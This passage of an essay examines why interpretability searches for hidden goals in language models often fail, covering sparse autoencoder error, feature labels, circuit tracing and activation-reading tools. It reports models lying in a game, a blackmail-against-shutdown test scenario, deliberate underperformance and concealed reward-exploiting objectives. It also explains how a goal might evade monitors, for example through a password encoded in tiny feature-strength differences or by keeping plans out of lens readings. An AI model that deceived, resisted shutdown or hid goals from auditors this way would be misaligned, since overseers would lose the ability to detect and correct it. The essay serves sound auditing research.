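Engels and colleagues studied what this error consists of, using published autoencoders for two sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and left out the beginning of each passage, where activations are easier to rebuild. This gave them about 247,000 activations. They fitted their predictors on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

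They first used a linear probe to predict the squared length of the reconstruction error from the original activation. The probe's predictions accounted for between 70% and 95% of the variation in squared length (R²), depending on the model, layer and autoencoder.

Missing features could explain why such a simple prediction works. Suppose a dictionary lacks two features, where one adds (2, 0) to the activation when active and the other adds (0, 3). When one or both are active, the missing part is (2, 0), (0, 3) or (2, 3), with a squared length of 4, 9 or 13. A linear probe with weights 2 and 3 gives exactly these values. If the features' strengths vary or their directions are not quite perpendicular, the prediction becomes approximate.

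Engels and colleagues then predicted the error vector itself by multiplying the activation by a table of learned weights. This worked less well, with an R² between 15% and 72%. They call the predicted part of the error linear and the rest nonlinear. If a missing feature's direction overlapped with no other feature's, its whole contribution would be in the linear part, because multiplying by fixed weights is enough to pick out one direction.

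Larger dictionaries had less linear error when the number of active features was held roughly constant. In the middle layers, which Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the nonlinear error stayed about the same. In other layers it fell somewhat, although there were too few autoencoders to be sure of the trend. Larger dictionaries learn more features, and in the middle layers only the linear error shrank, so the features that smaller dictionaries lack were probably in the linear part of the error.

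Engels and colleagues also trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error from one Gemma dictionary. About 54% of the variance in the linear part remained unexplained, compared with about 59% in the nonlinear part. Feature labels were about 5 percentage points more accurate for the linear part. These differences are small, and the nonlinear part has some structure, since its autoencoder explained about 41% of the variance.

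Their preferred explanation is that most of the nonlinear error comes from the autoencoder's own mistakes, such as wrong strengths for features it has learned. They tested their method on artificial activations built from a dictionary's features, controlling how much noise they added and at which stage. Its estimates closely matched the amounts added. The method worked less well when they built the activations from random directions, so it may depend on assumptions about how real features are arranged.

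Another of their experiments fits this explanation less well. They kept the dictionary fixed but used a slower and better procedure to choose the active features and their strengths. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. If wrong strengths caused most of the nonlinear error, choosing better ones should have reduced it. The learned directions could still be slightly wrong, and this procedure would not correct them.

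The linear part is a good reason for someone looking for a hidden goal to try a larger dictionary. The nonlinear part may contain no goal if it consists of the autoencoder's mistakes. But if it holds information that the model doesn't store as directions, it could include a goal that no sparse autoencoder would list as a feature. These experiments don't establish how much of the nonlinear part is mistakes and how much is such information.

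The results from the 97,000 test activations also provide almost no information about very rare states. A state active on one token in a million had about a 9% chance of occurring even once among them.

The error on individual tokens may be more useful than the average. In the earlier example, a dictionary that misses 0.01% of the variance on an ordinary token would miss about 20% on the tokens where the hidden goal was active. That is about 2,000 times the usual error, so those tokens would show up in a list of the tokens with the largest errors. With a dictionary that normally misses 20%, the error would only double, which could easily pass for normal variation. The list also helps only if the goal is active somewhere in the text.

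### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Variance counts a change in the activation the same whether or not the model uses it. A more direct test is to replace the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. If the autoencoder missed only noise, the predictions should be about as good as before.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with a reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4's predictions were then only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on another common measure.

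The 98.2% is measured against an activation of all zeros, which ruins the model's predictions. Suppose the model's usual loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is 2, and replacing the activation with zeros raises it to 12. A reconstruction that gives a loss of 2.18 then recovers 98.2% of the difference. But loss falls slowly as developers train models with more computing power, so a rise of 0.18 can undo the effect of a great deal of it. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer the comparison by computing power.

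Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on the two parts of the error. They put the reconstruction into Gemma 2 9B and added back either the linear or the nonlinear part. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The improvement from the nonlinear part doesn't show whether that part contains anything of its own, since correcting an autoencoder's mistakes would also improve the predictions.

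Loss has the same weakness as variance, because it is also an average. Suppose a hidden goal is active on one token in a million, and removing it raises the loss by 10 on each of those tokens. The average loss would rise by only 0.00001. A reconstruction could therefore omit the goal and still preserve the model's measured performance almost perfectly.

More recent work suggests that good reconstruction doesn't ensure that features explain particular behaviours either. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested how well the effects of individual features account for their combined effect on a model's behaviour, using six matched autoencoders for Gemma 3 1B and three simple language tasks, including copying and subject-verb agreement. Unexplained variance was almost unrelated to how badly the individual effects failed to account for the combined effect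 (correlations between −0.11 and 0.03). A measure based on the combined effects correlated more strongly (0.20 to 0.43). These tasks have little to do with hidden goals, but a searcher who explains behaviour by adding up the effects of features also assumes that the individual effects account for the combined one.

### Error nodes in circuit tracing

Researchers who trace circuits have to account for the reconstruction error, because it affects later layers. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder, which takes the input to one of the model's processing steps and predicts the output using sparse features. They replaced these steps with transcoder features in every layer to build a "replacement model" whose computation is easier to read.

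For an 18-layer language model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test set excluded easy prompts, so the two models would probably agree more often on ordinary text. Part of the difficulty is that an error in one layer changes the next layer's input, so errors can build up.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues calculate what the transcoder misses at each layer and token and add it back. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence that the features explain the output, because the correction would produce it even if the features were useless. They note that the two models may still use different mechanisms, and they test this by changing features and comparing the effects.

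The result is a graph whose lines show how features influence each other and the output. Each correction appears as an *error node*. Lines lead out of an error node because the correction influences later features, but none lead into it because nobody has explained where the correction comes from.

Suppose researchers trace an answer about trade that is slanted towards one country back to a feature for "favourable tone", and find that half of that feature's input comes from error nodes. The graph can't show what caused that half, which might be an ordinary detail of grammar or a secret loyalty to that country. It does show how much is unexplained, which a list of feature labels would not.

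*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same method and points out that the corrections are specific to one input, so the corrected model matches the original only on that prompt. A graph with no sign of a hidden goal is therefore a null result for a single prompt, and the error nodes may contribute much more on another prompt.

The graphs can also have millions of lines even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues usually remove about nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The graphs also treat the model's attention as given, so they show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. In one example, the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" appears to have hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by directing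 attention. A goal that worked mainly by directing attention to certain words could be equally hard to see.

In an earlier method, researchers built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features and included the reconstruction error as an extra node. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that removing the error nodes from the model's main stream of activations severely disrupted the model, so the features the researchers understood could not perform the task without the unexplained part. The circuits they interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21, on a scale where 1 means that a circuit fully reproduces the model's performance on the task.

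The essay *What is the functional role of SAE errors* argues that nodes nobody can interpret defeat the purpose of looking for interpretable circuits. One idea in its discussion is that the error may contain features that are weak but occupy several dimensions. Researchers have found circular representations in some models, for example, which need at least two dimensions. An autoencoder would have to use several dictionary entries to represent such a feature and would gain very little accuracy, because the feature is weak. A later layer could still amplify it. If this hypothesis is right, a feature could be important to the model and fairly common but still be missing from the dictionary.

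### Safety-relevant behaviour in the remainder

*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) found that a behaviour suppressed through an autoencoder's features can return through the part of the activation that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct. Google DeepMind's experiments on harmful intent also suggest that this part matters for safety, since a probe was less accurate on reconstructions than on the original activations.

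Both results make it hard to dismiss the unreconstructed part as noise, though neither shows that ordinary training puts hidden goals there. If researchers find no suspicious feature, or find one and switch it off, the rest of the activation may still contain enough to produce the behaviour they were worried about.

### Running only the part that researchers understand

Neel Nanda has asked whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could say that it contained no machinery for deception. One response is that they might not need to understand the rest, because they could run only the part they understood. If that part were 99.9% of the model, any machinery for deception in the other 0.1% would be gone without anyone having found it. The reduced model might still be capable enough for useful research or for supervising other AI systems.

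Another option is to delete the unexplained part of the activations. With sparse autoencoders, a simple version would pass the reconstruction on to the next layer and discard the error. This has an advantage over searching for a hidden goal. A rare goal that has no feature is a serious problem for a search, but discarding the error would help to remove that goal.

Replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction might not remove all of the goal's signal. Suppose the goal's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the dictionary has a feature along (1, 0) but none close to the goal. The best reconstruction from that feature is (0.6, 0). A later layer that detects the goal by taking the dot product with (0.6, 0.8) would then get 0.36 instead of 1, and a sufficiently sensitive layer might still respond to this weaker signal. With more features that partly overlap the goal, more of the signal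 could get through.

The reduced model would also be less capable. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations in a single layer of GPT-4, it performed like a model trained with 10% of the compute, and a developer would have to replace them in every layer. Some of the lost capability might be useful for safety, such as part of the model's ability to recognise harmful requests. Another participant in the debate with Nanda doubted that researchers are close to 99.9%, because existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of the small parts of a model that they cover.

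Nanda doubts that researchers would understand even the part they kept, in the current sense of the word. A reconstruction depends on the exact strength of each feature, but a label only indicates roughly what the feature responds to, so the exact strengths could carry information that nobody has noticed.

For example, suppose that features for "trade" and "exports" normally have the same strength in discussions of trade, but "trade" is stronger by 0.01 whenever the text contains a certain password. A unit in a later layer could compute

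ReLU(100 × (*trade* − *exports*))

This gives 1 when the password is present and 0 otherwise. Someone who read the labels would see two ordinary features, both active on a text about trade. The reconstruction would pass the difference of 0.01 on to the next layer, and the goal would work in the reduced model as it did in the original.

Nanda also points out that features may not mean quite what researchers think. If researchers gave a feature a harmless but wrong label, they would count it among the parts they understand and keep it.

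He accepts that a stricter definition of understanding might solve these problems. Gao and colleagues ran a test that comes close to using such a definition. They explained each feature in a GPT-2 dictionary with short patterns of tokens that should activate it. They then replaced each feature's actual strength with the value its explanation predicted, rebuilt the activation from these values, and let GPT-2 continue its computation. In the password example, this would erase the difference of 0.01 unless an explanation mentioned the password.

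GPT-2 then predicted text better than if Gao and colleagues had explained only bigrams (pairs of neighbouring tokens). That is a very low standard for a language model. Better explanations would probably preserve more of GPT-2's ability, since patterns of tokens can't describe most abstract concepts. But the experiment suggests that much of a model's performance depends on details that simple explanations leave out.

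Even with a stricter definition, Nanda would worry that the 99.9% includes a very large number of small rules of thumb whose combined effects nobody knows. The 200 small habits described earlier, which together make a model favour one country, could all pass such a test. Even if researchers understood each habit perfectly, the reduced model would still have all of them.

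## Features that are present but silent, mislabelled or dismissed

A search can miss a hidden goal even when the model represents it as a feature and the dictionary has learned that feature. The feature may be inactive on every test input, or active but ranked too low for anyone to examine. Someone who does examine it may trust a misleading label, or may understand it correctly and decide that it is harmless.

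### Features that nobody looks at

Templeton and colleagues had too many features to inspect them all, so they mainly found interesting ones by writing a prompt on some subject and seeing which features it activated most strongly. A searcher who runs 50 prompts of 100 tokens each and reads the 50 strongest features at every token can see at most 250,000 different features, which is less than 1% of a dictionary with 34 million. She will probably see far fewer, because common features recur. If the hidden goal is active on one token in a million of such text, there is a 0.5% chance that it is active on any of her 5,000 tokens.

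Prompts written to find particular features should work better. Templeton and colleagues had Claude write sets of prompts on a theme, such as AIs that pretend to be good. They kept the features that were active on every prompt and often discarded those that were also active on contrasting prompts. This works well when the searcher guesses the right theme, but the second step would also discard a feature representing a goal that was active on all prompts.

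The features that activate most strongly may not be the ones that matter to a model's answer. Claude 3 Sonnet was given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and it used features for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, and for California. These ranked 70th and 97th by strength across the prompt, so someone who read only the top 50 would have missed both. Only three of the ten strongest features were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer.

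Templeton and colleagues did better by estimating how much each feature contributed to the model's preference for one answer over another. Eight of the method's top ten features were among the ten with the largest effects, although the researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked. But the method can only be used to explain a particular output, and a hidden goal may not have influenced any of the outputs the searcher has.

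### When the concept is present but the feature is silent

A feature has high *specificity* if the concept in its label is present whenever the feature is active. (This is not the medical specificity mentioned earlier.) It has high *feature sensitivity* if it is active whenever the concept is present. A feature that responds to 10 of 1,000 texts about fraud, and to nothing else, has perfect specificity and a feature sensitivity of 1%. Its label would look excellent because every text that activates it is about fraud.

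For a null result, feature sensitivity matters more. A silent "fraud" feature is evidence against the model representing fraud only if the feature would probably have been active had the model been representing it.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues measured specificity by asking Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features against their labels. The strong activations matched the labels very well. Sensitivity was harder to measure because this requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. A feature may also represent something narrower than its label suggests. Templeton and colleagues did only a basic check of sensitivity, finding that the Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

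Anthropic researchers revisited the problem that July in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online series of interpretability articles. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant each of the four concepts was to 160,000 short snippets of text. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test. The features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions were mostly silent even in snippets that Claude rated highly relevant. For example, the brain sciences feature did not respond to a passage about how nerve fibres regrow after an injury, nor the tourist attractions feature to one about Angkor Wat.

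Other features in the dictionary were more sensitive. One that responds to the history of tourist attractions was active in every snippet rated at least 9 out of 10 for relevance. For brain sciences, the most sensitive feature seemed to represent experiments on human subjects, which someone searching for the topic might not connect with the brain. The researchers concluded that several features together often represent a broad topic, but they couldn't account for all the clear examples this way.

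Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using labels. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores in a dictionary of about a million, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts and 23 to at most a fifth.

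Bad imitations do not seem to explain these failures. When people compared texts that had failed to activate a feature with its real examples, they rated 79% of the texts indistinguishable, compared with 83% of other real examples.

The average score was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries with 65,000 features, and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. A larger dictionary is more likely to include a feature for a rare goal, but its features miss about twice as many of the texts they should respond to. Tian and colleagues found that scores fell similarly as dictionaries grew in all seven types of autoencoder they tested, including the Matryoshka design.

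These averages are much more reassuring than Anthropic's results, partly because the two tests measure different things. A feature that responds only to neuroscience books and courses would score well in Tian and colleagues' test, where the new texts would also be about books and courses, but badly as a detector of "brain sciences". Someone who searches for features by label relies on the second kind of score.

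Tian and colleagues also had to leave out about 79% of the features they sampled from the million-feature dictionary. These features either had fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens or stopped responding when the examples were cut to a few words on either side. A feature for a hidden goal could easily be both rare and dependent on a long context.

Testing more texts, like repeating a search, helps only if a feature's failures to activate are random. Anthropic's snippets seemed to fall into types that activated different sets of features, so a feature may never activate on the type of text being tested.

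### Labels that come from other texts

Someone looking for a hidden goal may see the right feature and still be misled by its label. Automatic labels are based on the texts that activate a feature, usually ordinary documents, so a label may not describe what the feature does when the model is acting as an assistant.

Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although it cannot forget text it can still read. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. In documents, this feature activates on descriptions of people torn between two choices. When the researchers set it to twice its maximum value, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. A search for labels about lying would have missed this feature.

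In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They extracted features and steered the model with them, changing a feature's strength to influence what the model writes. But steering was fragile, and its effects depended on the layer, the size of the change and the context. Some features were active in unexpected ways, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. Another article, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, also describes clusters of features that seem to represent similar concepts but activate in different contexts.

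Steering is the main way to check a feature's label, so its fragility matters. Ronge and colleagues point out that an automatic label is no evidence of how the feature affects the model's behaviour, which researchers use steering to test. If the results depend heavily on the settings, the label could be right even when steering fails to change the model's behaviour, and a success at one setting is only weak support for the label.

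Ronge and colleagues could not test Claude, so they had to assume that Llama's features are broadly comparable to Claude's. They conclude that research should shift from interpreting internal representations to predicting and controlling outputs. That would avoid the problem of labelling features, but it would not help much with a hidden goal, which by definition doesn't show up in tested behaviour.

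### Lies in a game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked whether features labelled as deception are active when a model lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which each player secretly belongs to the Liberal or Fascist team. The model reads an invented transcript of the first rounds and learns that it is the hidden leader of the Fascists. The other players then demand to know which team it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the model will probably lose if it tells the truth but may win if it says it is a Liberal.

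All 38 models lied at least once, including models from the Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They also lied in versions without political terms, such as one about snails and slugs. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran only 2 to 30 trials per model and call their findings preliminary, so these results don't establish how often any particular model lies.

They then examined features from Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries. Only one of the features they expected, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. Four others were silent during most of the lies:

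- "deception and betrayal"
- "falsehoods in political speech"
- "deception and manipulation"
- "misinformation in news contexts"

DeLeeuw and colleagues also adjusted more than 100 features with labels related to deception in Llama 3.3 70B. The model went on lying whether they turned these features down or up. Using the same method on a feature for bananas, they could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

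The features may represent deception but have failed to respond to a clear case of it, or their labels may be wrong. DeLeeuw and colleagues allow for both explanations, and also for the possibility that strategic lying is spread over many features.

The second reading seems more likely for at least some of the features, in that their labels overstate what they detect. A feature labelled "misinformation in news contexts" presumably got its label from texts that discuss misinformation. In the game, the model writes a short false statement about its team, which contains nothing about news and reads just like a true one. There is no particular reason to expect a feature for text about lying to be active when the model lies.

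The steering results fit this reading, since a feature that only responds to the topic of deception would not control whether the model deceives. But they don't rule out the first reading, because other features may have carried the same information, or the steering may have been too weak or too strong.

Training a probe on activations from true and false answers in the game could separate the two readings. If the probe could tell the answers apart but no combination of features could, the problem would be in the dictionary. If some feature with an unrelated label did as well as the probe, the problem would be in the labels. The probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on false denials suggests that the activations often contain the information.

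The feature that was active, "secrecy in interactions", is also hard to interpret. The game involves secrecy whether or not the model lies, so the feature might be active in honest games too. An auditor who treated it as a sign of deception would have caught these lies, but might also have flagged a model that told the truth.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success without labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and the overall pattern of features differed between cases where it traded and cases where it refused. Some of the features that differed most were about financial transactions and code for executing trades. These differences may only reflect more trading in one group of texts, so the result is weak evidence that the features track dishonesty.

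### Knowing about deception and intending it

A feature for deception is compatible with a model knowing what lies are, being able to lie, or intending to lie. Templeton and colleagues found features for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns and biding one's time in Claude 3 Sonnet. They did not think these features should change anyone's view of how dangerous the model was, since its training text contained many stories about betrayal and killer robots.

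Steering can provide evidence of what a model is able to do. When Templeton and colleagues raised the secrecy feature to five times its maximum activation, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. This shows that the model could form such a plan with the feature forced on, but not that it would do so otherwise.

To find evidence of intention, researchers would need to know when a feature becomes active without their activating it, and what the model then does with it. Even that evidence can be ambiguous. When someone asks Claude about itself, features for destructive AI and for entrapment become active. The model might have bad intentions, or it might be using the destructive AI feature to explain that it was trained to be harmless.

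### The judgement inside a null result

Every capable model trained on human text has features for deception, so a null result usually means that the searchers found nothing they considered incriminating. Its value as evidence depends on their threshold for calling something incriminating.

Suppose reviewers give each model a suspicion score based on its features. Harmless models average 0, models with a hidden goal average 1.5, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The probability of a hidden goal before the search is 10%.

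| Score needed to raise an alarm | Harmless models flagged | Models with a hidden goal flagged | Probability of a hidden goal after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 93% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 16% | 69% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 2% | 31% | 7.3% |

The tool and its readings are the same in all three rows. With the lowest bar, a null result is strong evidence, but the developer has to investigate half of its harmless models. With the highest bar, false alarms are rare, but a null result is weak evidence. A developer might set a low bar and investigate every alarm, but the investigators then have to decide which alarms to dismiss, and each real goal they dismiss makes the whole search less sensitive.

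Larger dictionaries make the choice harder. If a dictionary has 10,000 features related to safety, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking incriminating by accident, a harmless model will produce about ten false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, reviewers would need a standard so strict that an innocent feature would meet it only about five times in a million. They would probably also dismiss many real signs of a hidden goal.

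Reviewers can rely less on their own judgement if they compare the model with an earlier version. A feature for betrayal that both versions use in the same way probably comes from novels in the training data. One that became active in conversations only after the last stage of training deserves more attention. The comparison would not reveal a goal that the earlier version already had.

### Reading activations as words

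Several tools from 2026 produce words directly from an activation, without needing a labelled dictionary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text.

They first measure how a tiny change to the activation at one layer and token changes the activations at the final layer, for that token and all later ones. The results form a table of numbers called a Jacobian. Averaging these tables over many tokens and 1,000 prompts gives one table *J* for each layer, which represents the layer's typical influence on what the model goes on to say. For an activation **h**, the lens computes

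softmax(*W* × norm(*J***h**))

Here norm rescales the numbers, *W* is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The reading consists of the tokens with the highest probabilities.

Suppose **h** is (1, 2) and the vocabulary has two words, "fake" with weights (1, 0) and "river" with weights (0, 1). An older method called the logit lens applies *W* directly, which gives "fake" a score of 1 and "river" a score of 2. But if later layers typically swap the two numbers, then, ignoring rescaling, *J***h** is (2, 1) and the Jacobian lens ranks "fake" first. The Jacobian lens can therefore read earlier layers that store information differently from later ones.

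Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test scenario where an AI assistant learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the readings included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", and later "murder". They also included "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

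A reviewer would have found these readings hard to judge. "Murder" looks damning, but the model behaved well in every ordinary run and refused in most runs even without those directions. A reviewer who dismissed the reading as the natural result of a sinister story, though, would have missed a real tendency that the model's awareness of being tested was helping to suppress.

### What silence from the lens covers

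The lens can name only concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" appears as two words, which the reader has to put together, and a more unusual idea might not appear in any recognisable form. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to longer phrases by giving each candidate phrase its own direction and comparing that direction with the activation. Even a list of the right words doesn't show how they are related. "Secret", "user" and "protect" could describe a model keeping a secret from the user or one keeping the user's secret.

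The lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. At later layers, a small number of the lens's directions can capture at most 10% of an activation's variance, but the part they capture has a disproportionate influence on what the model can report. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another using only this part of its representation, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used only the rest.

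The rest of the model's activations still affect other behaviour. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked what part of speech came next, "adjective" appeared in the lens readings. When they asked only for the next word, the model correctly gave an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the readings. The model had used information that the lens did not show. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, a model prevented from using the part of its activations that the lens reads still converses normally but loses its more complex reasoning.

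A null result from the lens is therefore better evidence against a plan that the model is reasoning about than against a practised habit. It is fairly informative about a schemer that weighs its options, but would be much less so about the 200 small habits that together favour one country. Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan would have to appear in it.

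Models also have some control over which concepts appear in the readings. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to either concentrate on a concept or ignore it while copying an unrelated sentence. The concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it, but still more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned at all. So a model that tried to keep its plans out of the readings might partly succeed.

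### Descriptions in full sentences

A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation in ordinary English. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), one copy of the model receives the activation where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description. A second network turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards descriptions that let the second network rebuild the original. The description replaces a sparse autoencoder's list of features, so nobody has to label anything afterwards.

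A description can lead to a good reconstruction and still contain false statements. For instance, it might correctly say that the text is a legal letter but wrongly say that its writer is angry. If the second network makes little use of the mention of anger, the mistake hardly affects the reconstruction score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that this problem comes from the training objective, whatever the model or its size.

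The description may also reveal nothing beyond what is in the text. Before the main training, both networks learn from Claude-written summaries of the preceding text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports evidence that the publicly released versions mostly summarise their input and rely heavily on invented quotations from it. It points out that such a tool can outperform someone reading the transcript only when the activations contain something the transcript lacks, such as a secret learnt in training. If the tool only summarises, a description that doesn't mention a hidden goal provides no evidence beyond what the transcript already provides.

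Other experiments show that the descriptions can include information that isn't in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. When three versions of one model, each with a different word, read identical text, the tool gave three different answers, which it could not have done by only rewriting the text.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the method to the difference between a trained model's activations and the original model's. It recovered the secret word in most cases, even before the trained model had written anything. The method did less well at detecting emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally. On that task, it beat a method that looked only at the model's outputs, but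 not the best existing methods for comparing two models. A single hidden word may be easier to describe than a broad change in a model's aims.

Even an accurate description of an activation has to leave out some features. If a goal contributes 1% of the activation's variance, mentioning it can improve the reconstruction by about 1% at most, so training only weakly rewards the tool for mentioning it. A few sentences about an activation with 200 active features will probably cover only the strongest. The goal might be one of the strongest on the token where the model acts on it, but the auditor would have to choose that token to describe.

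## Estimating the chance that the search would have found the goal

A search for a hidden goal can fail at any of the four conditions, so a null result is hard to interpret without an estimate of how often the whole search succeeds. Researchers can estimate the probability of meeting each condition separately and multiply the results. They can also plant goals in models and count how many the search finds.

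### Multiplying the four conditions

Suppose a developer makes the following estimates for a search with a sparse autoencoder:

1. There is an 80% chance that the model represents its hidden goal as a feature.
2. If it does, there is a 60% chance that the dictionary has learnt that feature.
3. If the dictionary has learnt it, there is a 70% chance that it is active on the inputs the researchers examine.
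4. If it is active, there is a 70% chance that someone recognises what it means.

These figures are illustrative, although the second, 0.6, is close to the share of London boroughs that had a feature in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Each condition is more likely than not to hold, but the sensitivity is only 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24, so the search misses about three-quarters of hidden goals. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a null result lowers a 10% prior probability of a hidden goal only to about 8.2%.

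Each estimate has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose half of all hidden goals are often active and half are rarely active. The dictionary contains 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, and the test prompts activate the same shares of each. Each condition then holds for half of all goals. Most of the goals in the dictionary are the often-active kind, so the prompts activate 82% of them, and both conditions hold for 41% of all goals. Multiplying the two separate estimates would give only 25%.

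Improving the weakest condition raises the chance of finding the goal the most. The table shows how that chance would change if the developer made one condition certain and left the others unchanged.

| Condition made certain | Sensitivity | Probability of a hidden goal after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 8.2% |
| The model represents the goal as a feature | 0.29 | 7.6% |
| The dictionary has learnt the feature | 0.39 | 6.6% |
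| The feature is active on the inputs | 0.34 | 7.2% |
| Someone recognises it | 0.34 | 7.2% |

Even a perfect dictionary would leave the probability at 6.6%. If the last three conditions were all certain, it would be 2.3%. The searchers can't lower it further by working harder, because the first condition depends on the model. To do that, they would need a tool that can find goals in some other form.

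Writing more varied prompts costs much less than training a larger dictionary. If better prompts raised the third estimate from 0.7 to 0.9, the sensitivity would be 0.30, whereas raising the second from 0.6 to 0.7 would give only 0.27. A larger dictionary may also lower the third estimate, since its features tend to miss more of the texts they should respond to. If it raised the second estimate to 0.8 but lowered the third to 0.6, the sensitivity would again be about 0.27.

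The developer might be wrong about all four figures. If each is 0.1 too high, the true sensitivity is 0.13 and the probability of a hidden goal after a null result is 9.3%. If each is 0.1 too low, the sensitivity is 0.40 and the probability is 6.5%. So the search provides fairly weak evidence even if the figures are off by this much. Small errors would matter much more to a claim of 99% sensitivity, because all four figures would have to be close to 1.

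### The auditing game

A positive control tests the whole search at once. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and they have flaws that the model can learn to exploit. They also trained the language model to conceal this objective.

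Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that teams identified the objective by inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder, which was one of several techniques available. Because the successful teams also had the training data, their success doesn't show how often interpretability alone would have been enough.

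It was important that the teams didn't know the answer. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a similar game with models that deliberately underperform on tests. The auditors did not use sparse autoencoders, since training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, the researchers tried published autoencoders on the models, knowing which ones were underperforming. They found features that could be weak evidence of deliberate errors, but disagreed about whether the autoencoders would have helped the auditors. Someone who knows the answer can easily see significance in a feature's label that a blind auditor would have passed over.

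Human teams can play each game only once, and there are too few expert auditors for statistically meaningful results. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore gave the game from Marks and colleagues to AI agents that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

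If the runs were independent and the pooling step always recognised a correct answer, four runs would be enough to reach 43%. Anthropic presumably pooled more than four, so either the runs tended to fail together or the pooling step sometimes missed the right answer. The figures may also be too high for a new model, because the researchers had used the same game while developing the agents.

These success rates are for one planted objective. To learn how many kinds of hidden goal a search can find, a developer needs to test it on many different planted objectives. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues ran an AI investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learnt their behaviours from documents and been trained less strongly not to confess. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the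 hardest group, which had learnt from demonstrations and been trained more strongly not to confess.

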